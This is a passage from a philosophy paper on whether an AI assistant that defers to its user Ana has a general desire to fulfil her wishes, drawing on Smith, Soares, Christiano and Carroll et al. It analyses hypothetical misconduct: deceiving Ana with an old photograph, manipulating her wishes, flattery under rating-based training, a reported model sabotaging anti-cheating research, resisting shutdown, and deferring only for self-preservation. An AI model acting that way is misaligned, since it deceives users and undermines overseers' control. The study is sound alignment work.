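Zhang raises a different objection, that the second-order desire is part of being rational. A person may want to keep her promises, treat her friends well and avoid hurting anyone. A desire to desire what she judges right would explain and unify these desires, so a rational person would have it. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord had already questioned this kind of argument. If I want coffee ice cream, he said, also wanting ice cream in general doesn't make me more rational. Zhang replies that a general desire to eat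 what I enjoy would make the particular desire less arbitrary. That seems true, but it doesn't show that the unifying desire must be about rightness. A desire that other people's lives go well would also unify the person's moral desires.

Zhang concludes that Dreier's theory collapses into internalism. But if the two theories are equivalent, internalism could also collapse into Dreier's theory, and Smith's disposition towards coherence could turn out to be a desire.

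### Does Smith's good person have the desire after all?

Smith thinks that desiring p disposes someone to bring p about. Let p be that Sean does whatever is right. Sean is disposed to do whatever he judges right, and he believes that doing so brings p about. So he seems to desire p, and this desire is de dicto, because the acts it leads to change with his judgements. This is the same reasoning as in the argument about Ana's assistant.

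This leaves Smith with a dilemma. If Sean's rational disposition is a desire to do what is right, then Smith's good person has the desire that Smith called a fetish. If it isn't a desire, then someone can be disposed to act as Smith's definition describes without having the desire, and the identity claim would lose its best support.

I think Smith can escape, because being disposed to do whatever one judges right is different from being disposed to do whatever one believes will *make* one do what is right. Suppose Sean has to choose between two jobs and judges that he may take either. One would often give him hard choices, some of which he expects to get wrong, while the other would hardly ever test him. If he desires to do whatever is right, he has a motive to take the easier job, since he would do wrong less often. If he is only disposed to want what he judges right, he has no such motive,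 because he judges that he may take either job.

So Sean can have the rational disposition without the desire, even by Smith's definition. His disposition has full breadth, since it applies to everything he judges right, but it isn't fully flexible. It therefore isn't an example of a disposition that is fully general and flexible without being a desire.

But the good person might also judge that she ought to take every available means of acting rightly. If so, she would study moral questions, avoid temptation and choose the easier job, and her disposition would meet Smith's definition. Smith could respond in at least three ways.

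He could say that she has a capacity for coherence, not an aim. According to Smith (2024), *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, agents are distinctive because they have and exercise capacities to know what the world is like and to satisfy their desires in it. These capacities can't all be further desires, or we would face the same regress as Carroll's Tortoise. To see how a capacity for coherence differs from a desire for it, suppose Sean judges that he should vote for the social democrats but still wants to vote libertarian, and someone offers him a drug that would erase the judgement. If he wanted coherence, he would have some motive to take the drug. If he merely had the capacity, his desire would tend to change to fit his judgement, and he needn't have any motive to take the drug.

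Zhang defends a version of this answer, on which the moral judgement produces the motivation and the disposition towards coherence only makes the motivation fit the judgement. But this doesn't distinguish the disposition from a desire. Janet may go out to buy a mango because she hears that a nearby shop has them, and her craving for one is still part of the explanation.

The answer also depends on whether the amoralist is incoherent. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Smith and Harcourt disagree even about someone who wants a result but doesn't want something she believes is necessary for it. Smith thinks she is incoherent and Harcourt thinks she isn't. If the amoralist isn't incoherent, the difference between him and Sean looks like a difference in what they want. Alexander Miller also objected that internalists explain nothing by appealing to the necessary connection if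 it is true by definition.

Smith's second option is to say that desire requires feeling. In 2024 he describes intrinsic desire as both affective and motivational, so someone who desires p is disposed to be pleased when she imagines p, as well as to act. On this view, if the good person isn't disposed to be pleased by the thought of doing right as such, she doesn't have the de dicto desire, whatever she is disposed to do. Smith could then keep his contrast, but he would have to give up the identity claim, as would anyone who adds pleasure to their theory of desire.

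Finally, Smith could accept that the good person has the de dicto desire and say that it stays in the background. He and Philip Pettit argued in 1990 that our desires help cause our actions while we attend to something else, such as a person's need. But Strandberg points out that externalists can say this too, so Smith couldn't then call the desire a fetish in their good person.

The first of the three answers seems best for people, because it lets Smith keep his definition of desire for ordinary aims, provided he can show that the amoralist is incoherent.

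### From one's own judgement to someone else's wish

The same answer doesn't work for Ana's assistant, because a capacity for coherence can't explain why it acts on its beliefs about her wishes. There is something odd about Sean if he judges that he should vote for the social democrats, believes that he would want to if he were fully rational, and still doesn't want to, but it isn't odd to believe that Ana wants miso and not want her to have it. The network that sells her information to advertisers believes she wants miso and doesn't want her to have it, and it may be perfectly coherent. A desire is the obvious alternative explanation for the assistant's behavior, so in this respect there is a stronger case for attributing a general desire to the assistant than to the good person.

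The assistant would be more like Sean if it judged that fulfilling Ana's wishes was right. It would then be following its own judgement, and her wishes would only provide the details. But suppose Ana wanted it to read her sister's diary, and it judged that this would be wrong. If it followed its own judgement, it would refuse, so its deference wouldn't be fully general. If it read the diary anyway, it could not be acting on a judgement that doing so was right.

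A fully general assistant avoids this conflict only if it judges that whatever Ana wants is right. In his last objection to Smith, Lillehammer argues that someone who acted on their moral judgements, however terrible, would have a moral fetish of their own. We could say something similar about an assistant that acted on Ana's wishes, however terrible. This would be a reason to think its desire was bad, but not to deny that it had one.

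Smith's original complaint about fetishism has less force here. We expect a good man to care about his wife for her own sake, but an assistant should want Ana to have low-salt soup only because she wants it. If the assistant's desire had the independence that helps David escape the charge of fetishism, it might persist after Ana had asked for the miso, and the assistant would be worse at deferring.

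Bosco's example of Haley is a closer comparison. Haley wants to eat whatever is healthy and relies on doctors and dietitians to tell her what that is. Leafy vegetables are usually healthy, but people who take the drug warfarin may have to avoid those that are high in vitamin K. If Haley started taking it, she would presumably stop wanting those vegetables as soon as her doctor explained this. Her particular desires change because her general desire to eat healthily stays the same, so we wouldn't conclude that the general desire isn't real or that her diet is only a habit.

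The assistant's changes of behaviour might still have a less general explanation, as the woman's change of mind about beggars did. When Ana's doctor lifts the restriction on salt and the assistant orders the miso, it might just want her to have food she enjoys that won't harm her. To rule this out, testers would need a change that no such desire could explain. Suppose Ana decides to eat only white food for a month for an art project, although she expects to hate every meal. An assistant that wants her to enjoy her food would have a reason to resist, while one with the de dicto desire would start looking for white food.

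## What exactly such a system would want

If the assistant starts looking for white food, we can rule out that it only wants Ana to enjoy her meals. But several desires besides the de dicto one would lead it to do that. To tell them apart, we can ask what would satisfy each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for Nora's desire for tea. She might own a cup of tea soon, own one someday, drink one soon or drink one someday, and presumably only drinking one soon would give her what she wants. Even that description may be too broad, since she could fairly complain if the tea was stale or contained arsenic.

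The assistant's desire has at least four candidates for its content:

- The thing requested: that Ana get the soup, the white food or whatever else she has just asked for.
- Fulfilment: that Ana's wishes be fulfilled.
- Its own conduct: that the assistant itself act as Ana wishes.
- Approval: that Ana approve of what the assistant does.

If the assistant wants only the things Ana asks for, it has a separate desire for each one, and each desire has to end when Ana's does. *On my AI Fable*, an essay on what machines might learn to want, warns that a robot that learned only "human wants cookie" would pursue cookies without knowing when to stop, as the machine in a well-known thought experiment pursues paper clips.

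The assistant's desire about its own conduct is "de se", meaning that it concerns the assistant as itself, not just as whatever fits some name or description. *De dicto and de se reference matters for alignment* explains that the "me" in such a thought is the one whose outputs the thinker controls. Suppose the assistant reads in a log that "unit 14" ignored one of Ana's requests, and doesn't realise that it is unit 14. If it wants only to act as Ana wishes, it doesn't yet see a failure of its own to correct, but if it wants her wishes fulfilled, it has a reason to deal with the request whoever unit 14 is.

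### A cake, a grave and a garden

On most days the four desires would lead to the same behaviour, so we need unusual cases to separate them.

Ana asks the assistant to order a birthday cake for her mother. Ana's sister then tells the assistant in confidence that she will bake a much better one as a surprise, unless she hears that someone has ordered a cake. An assistant that wants Ana's wish fulfilled leaves the cake to the sister, and so does one that just wants the party to have a good cake. An assistant that wants to act as Ana wishes orders the cake, because she asked it to. One that wants approval probably orders it too, since Ana would thank her sister for the baking and might blame the assistant for ignoring her request.

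Ana doesn't know about her sister's plan, but if she did, she would rather the assistant held off. If we count the wishes she would have if she were better informed, the assistant that cares about its own conduct also holds off, and the cake example no longer distinguishes it from the one that cares about fulfilment. Their motives still differ in kind. Some people won't tell a lie even to stop several other people from lying, because they care about not lying themselves. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that motives of this kind, which apply to a system's own actions, matter more for safety than whether the system cares about the same long-term outcomes as we do.

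In another case, Ana pays for fresh flowers every month on her grandmother's grave, in a country she will never visit again. The assistant could order the flowers and send her the florist's photograph, or it could order nothing and send her an old photograph. The old photograph would please her just as much and lower her bill, and nobody would find out. An assistant that wants approval sends the old photograph, while the other three assistants order the flowers.

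Ana wants a flat with a garden, which is hard to find at her price. The assistant could keep looking, or it could show her so many articles about slugs and hay fever that she comes to want a balcony instead. If it wants her to have the garden, it will keep looking, because changing her mind wouldn't get her one, but if it wants approval, it will change her mind as long as she won't notice what it did.

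| What the assistant wants | The cake | The flowers | The flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thing requested | Leaves it to her sister | Orders them | Keeps looking |
| Fulfilment | Leaves it to her sister | Orders them | Depends on which wishes count |
| Its own conduct | Orders one | Orders them | Depends on which wishes count |
| Approval | Orders one | Sends an old photograph | Changes her mind |

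Of the examples so far, only the flat can distinguish an assistant that wants Ana to have what she requested from one that wants her wishes fulfilled, and only if the wishes she comes to have later count. If only her present wishes count, we can still distinguish the two by whether the assistant has a reason to find out if she has other wishes. Wanting all her present wishes fulfilled gives it that reason, but wanting her to have a garden does not.

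### Present wishes or later ones

Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of finding Ana a flat with a garden if it keeps looking, and a 90% chance of finding one with a balcony if it changes her mind. We can count success in two ways:

- By the wish she has now, looking is worth 0.3 and changing her mind is worth 0.
- By whatever wish she ends up with, looking is worth 0.3 and changing her mind is worth 0.9.

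The assistant has to do one or the other, and "fulfil Ana's wishes" doesn't tell it which.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically by letting the way a person scores outcomes change over time. In one example, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. He scores the first exposure at −100, but once he has changed, he scores each further one at 100. Three exposures therefore add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him as long as it plans at least three steps ahead.

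Counting only the wishes a person starts with avoids this result but leads to others that seem as bad. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the system will keep him one and convert him back if he changes his mind. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him to become a poet and stay one.

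Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which wishes count and find a flaw in each. One rule uses the wishes that people would have had without the AI, so the AI could never help them to want better things. The most cautious rule lets the AI act only in ways that every version of the person would prefer to its doing nothing, and often there are none. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no definitive rule exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one.

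Following Ana's present wishes would rule out manipulating her, since she presumably doesn't want that, and would let the assistant help her stop craving cigarettes if she wanted to. But people also change their minds about which of their wishes should count. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant then has to go against either her earlier wish or her later one.

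### Does the disposition settle what the system wants?

A fully general assistant would do something in Alice's case, so its disposition favours one of her wishes even if nobody chose which one. This is the main reason to think full generality determines what the assistant wants. Its disposition also covers the cake, the flowers and the flat, and any two of the four desires would lead to different behaviour in at least one of these cases.

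Step 2 of the argument already rules out some of the candidates. It describes a system disposed to do whatever it believes will fulfil people's wishes. Such a system orders the flowers and leaves the cake to Ana's sister, so it doesn't want only approval or care only about its own conduct. But this result depends on describing the system in terms of fulfilment. A system disposed to do whatever it believes will win people's approval would have an equally general disposition. For a real network, we would have to find out which description was true, if any. A network might leave the cake to Ana's sister and still send the old photograph, in which case none of the four candidates would fit.

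Even if we knew everything about the disposition, some questions about what the system wants might remain open. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) follows Dennett in holding that we shouldn't attribute more specific content to a system than its responses call for. A thermostat can't tell rooms and boilers from other things, so at most it believes that something is too something. Frankish also considers whether a chatbot's beliefs are about the world or only about which sentences make good replies. He suspects that both readings fit its behaviour equally well and, if so, describe the same pattern. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the assistant wants Ana's wishes fulfilled or wants none of them unfulfilled, though a representationalist might say that its internal states settle the question.

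Training gives us much less reason to expect one content over the others. On an ordinary day, Ana asks for soup, nobody but the assistant is going to get it, she notices whether it comes, and she keeps wanting it. All four desires then lead the assistant to place the same order and earn the same score. Suppose we start out thinking the assistant is twice as likely to want approval as fulfilment. Each ordinary success is equally probable under either desire, so after 10,000 successes the odds are still 2 to 1. We also can't settle the matter by asking what function training gave the deference, because the same training history fits all four desires.

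Nate Soares, who works on AI safety, compares training to evolution in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and getting these things helped them pass on their genes in the conditions in which they evolved. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible, but people later invented birth control. Soares expects an AI's targets to be a similar mix of things that went together with high scores in training.

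Where training does include unusual cases, it may favour a desire for approval. A rater who sees only the photograph will score the old photograph as highly as a new one. Carroll and colleagues point out that in standard chatbot training on human ratings, people judge a reply after reading it, so it can also score well by flattering them or hiding information.

Alex Meinke suggests that learning from a huge body of text, before any scoring, could favour goals about the real world over goals confined to the system's current task. He mentions a model that learned to value reward and then sabotaged research meant to stop models from cheating to get it, apparently to benefit future copies of itself. Meinke calls this only mild evidence, and it concerns reward rather than deference. If the same holds for deference, training would be more likely to produce an assistant that cares about fulfilment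 than one that cares only about its own conduct.

The disposition may well have a definite content, except where differences in content wouldn't affect behaviour. But we can infer little about that content from the training that produced the disposition.

### Soares and Christiano on wanting

Soares wrote his post in response to a broader claim people were making in 2023, that language models didn't seem to want anything. He replied that the models also did badly at long projects, which he thought was nearly the same fact. Long projects keep running into obstacles, and a system that pursued something new each time it met one would never finish. To finish, it would have to keep returning to its original target.

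Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Soares makes no claim about what goes on inside such a system. By his definition, an assistant that tries a second café when the first has closed wants Ana to have her soup.

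Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the post that a system might be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X. We could test this by asking it which action would produce the most Y. If it works just as hard at that, it may only be skilled at finding means to whatever end the prompt's writer supplies.

Christiano thought Soares's argument relied on two senses of "want". A language model that gets around obstacles when told to already wants things in the sense Soares defined, but arguments that AI is dangerous depend on wants that people can't change just by writing a different prompt. Another commenter replied that a want that people can control is still a want, and that whether they can control it is a separate question. Christiano did expect some systems to have lasting wants. He thought a system that earns high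 reward in many different contexts is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it.

Ana's assistant looks a lot like the system in Christiano's objection, with her wishes in place of the prompt. On Monday it works around every obstacle to low-salt soup, and on Tuesday it drops the soup and does the same for miso. We can describe it as having many temporary targets, one for each request, or as having one lasting target, that Ana get what she wants, with soup and miso only as ways of reaching it.

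Frankish thinks chatbots have a single lasting desire, which is to play what he calls the "chat game". The player has to produce replies that are cooperative by the standards of human conversation, and on his view chatbots want to give a particular reply only because the game requires it. He argues that this one desire is enough to predict what they do, so we needn't suppose they also want to inform or advise anybody. One lasting desire would likewise explain all of the assistant's lunches. If the assistant instead desired each passing target, we would need a new desire for each lunch and an explanation of why it appeared.

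But a simpler description isn't necessarily right. We can also look for differences in behaviour, which should appear when something gets in the way of deferring itself, not just the soup. As another commenter on Soares's post pointed out, a chess program that can beat anyone will do nothing to stop you from turning over the board.

Suppose a fault stops Ana's messages from arriving. An assistant with only passing targets finishes its errands and then does nothing, while one with the lasting target tries to find out why her messages have stopped. Or suppose a stranger logs in as Ana and orders caviar. An assistant that pursues whatever the latest message requests buys it, but one that wants Ana's wishes fulfilled has a reason to check who is asking.

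If the assistant passes these tests, then by Soares's definition it wants Ana's wishes fulfilled. Christiano's point that it will drop one target for another is then no longer an objection, because anyone who wanted her wishes fulfilled would drop the soup once she wanted miso. The system in step 2 would pass, but a model that simply pursues whatever its prompt asks for would fail, so Christiano's objection still applies to that model.

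Some philosophers think only currently active desires are real, so they would count only the passing targets as desires, even for the system in step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that inactive desires help explain what we notice. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea in her boyfriend's kitchen because she already wanted to know what tea was available. The assistant's lasting target could likewise explain why it notices a new café between requests.

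Which wishes count also matters more when the target is lasting. Soares warns that a system with the wrong target would treat anyone trying to shut it down as an obstacle. If Ana wants to switch the assistant off for good and it cares about her present wishes, it has good reason to let her. But if it also cares about her future wishes, it may have a reason to stay on and fulfil them.

### Deferring for the sake of something else

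Suppose the assistant wants its developers to keep it running, and it defers to Ana because they shut down systems that don't defer. It orders the flowers, checks who wants the caviar, and never lets her down. Its desire that her wishes be fulfilled is then merely instrumental, even though it has deferred in every observed case.

Now the developers announce that they will shut it down tonight whatever it does. Deferring no longer helps it to keep running, so if it was deferring only for that reason, it will stop. A fully general assistant will go on serving Ana until the last minute. This suggests an argument that full generality rules out merely instrumental deference:

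1. If the assistant defers only as a means to some end, it won't defer when it believes that deferring doesn't serve that end.
2. Full generality covers a case in which it believes this.
3. In that case, a fully general assistant still defers.
4. So a fully general assistant doesn't defer only as a means to that end.

The argument works against several ends at once, because a fully general disposition covers even cases where deferring serves none of them. Deferring about the flowers, for example, gains the assistant no extra approval, because Ana would approve of the old photograph just as much. But the argument still allows for mixed motives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, a father may want his child to do well both for the child's own sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep. The assistant could also want Ana's wishes fulfilled for their own sake and want to keep running.

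A waiter who learned to be polite for tips may stay polite out of habit where nobody tips. But habit doesn't explain why the assistant, once its reason has gone, would spend its last evening finding new ways round new obstacles to what Ana wants.

Step 2 is harder to defend, because deferring might serve some ends in every possible case. Perhaps the assistant wants to be a good assistant and thinks that being one consists in fulfilling Ana's wishes. Its desire to fulfil them is then a realizer desire. It wants to fulfil them because doing so is an instance of being a good assistant, not as a means to something else or for its own sake. We could separate the two desires only by changing the assistant's mind about what a good assistant does. If it came to think that good assistants sometimes overrule people and began to overrule Ana, we would know that it had wanted to be a good assistant more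 than it wanted her wishes fulfilled.

The assistant might also have a false belief that nothing in its experience could correct. Suppose it is convinced that a hidden inspector sees everything and will delete it if it ever fails Ana. It serves her when the developers are asleep, when the logs are off, and even when the developers say they will shut it down regardless, because it thinks only the inspector decides whether it survives. It then defers in every situation it could ever meet, but only because it wants to survive.

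Whether this assistant's deference is fully general then depends on whether we include cases in which it has lost that belief. An action-based theorist should include them, since a disposition can concern conditions that never arise. By her standard, the assistant defers in every situation it could actually meet, but its disposition has an exception that would appear if someone removed the belief. However, the belief may be so central to the network that removing it would leave us testing a different system.

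A representationalist could instead look at how the network reaches its decisions. If the network worked out what the inspector would do each time before deciding to help Ana, that would be strong evidence that its deference was instrumental, even if the belief never changed and the assistant never let Ana down.
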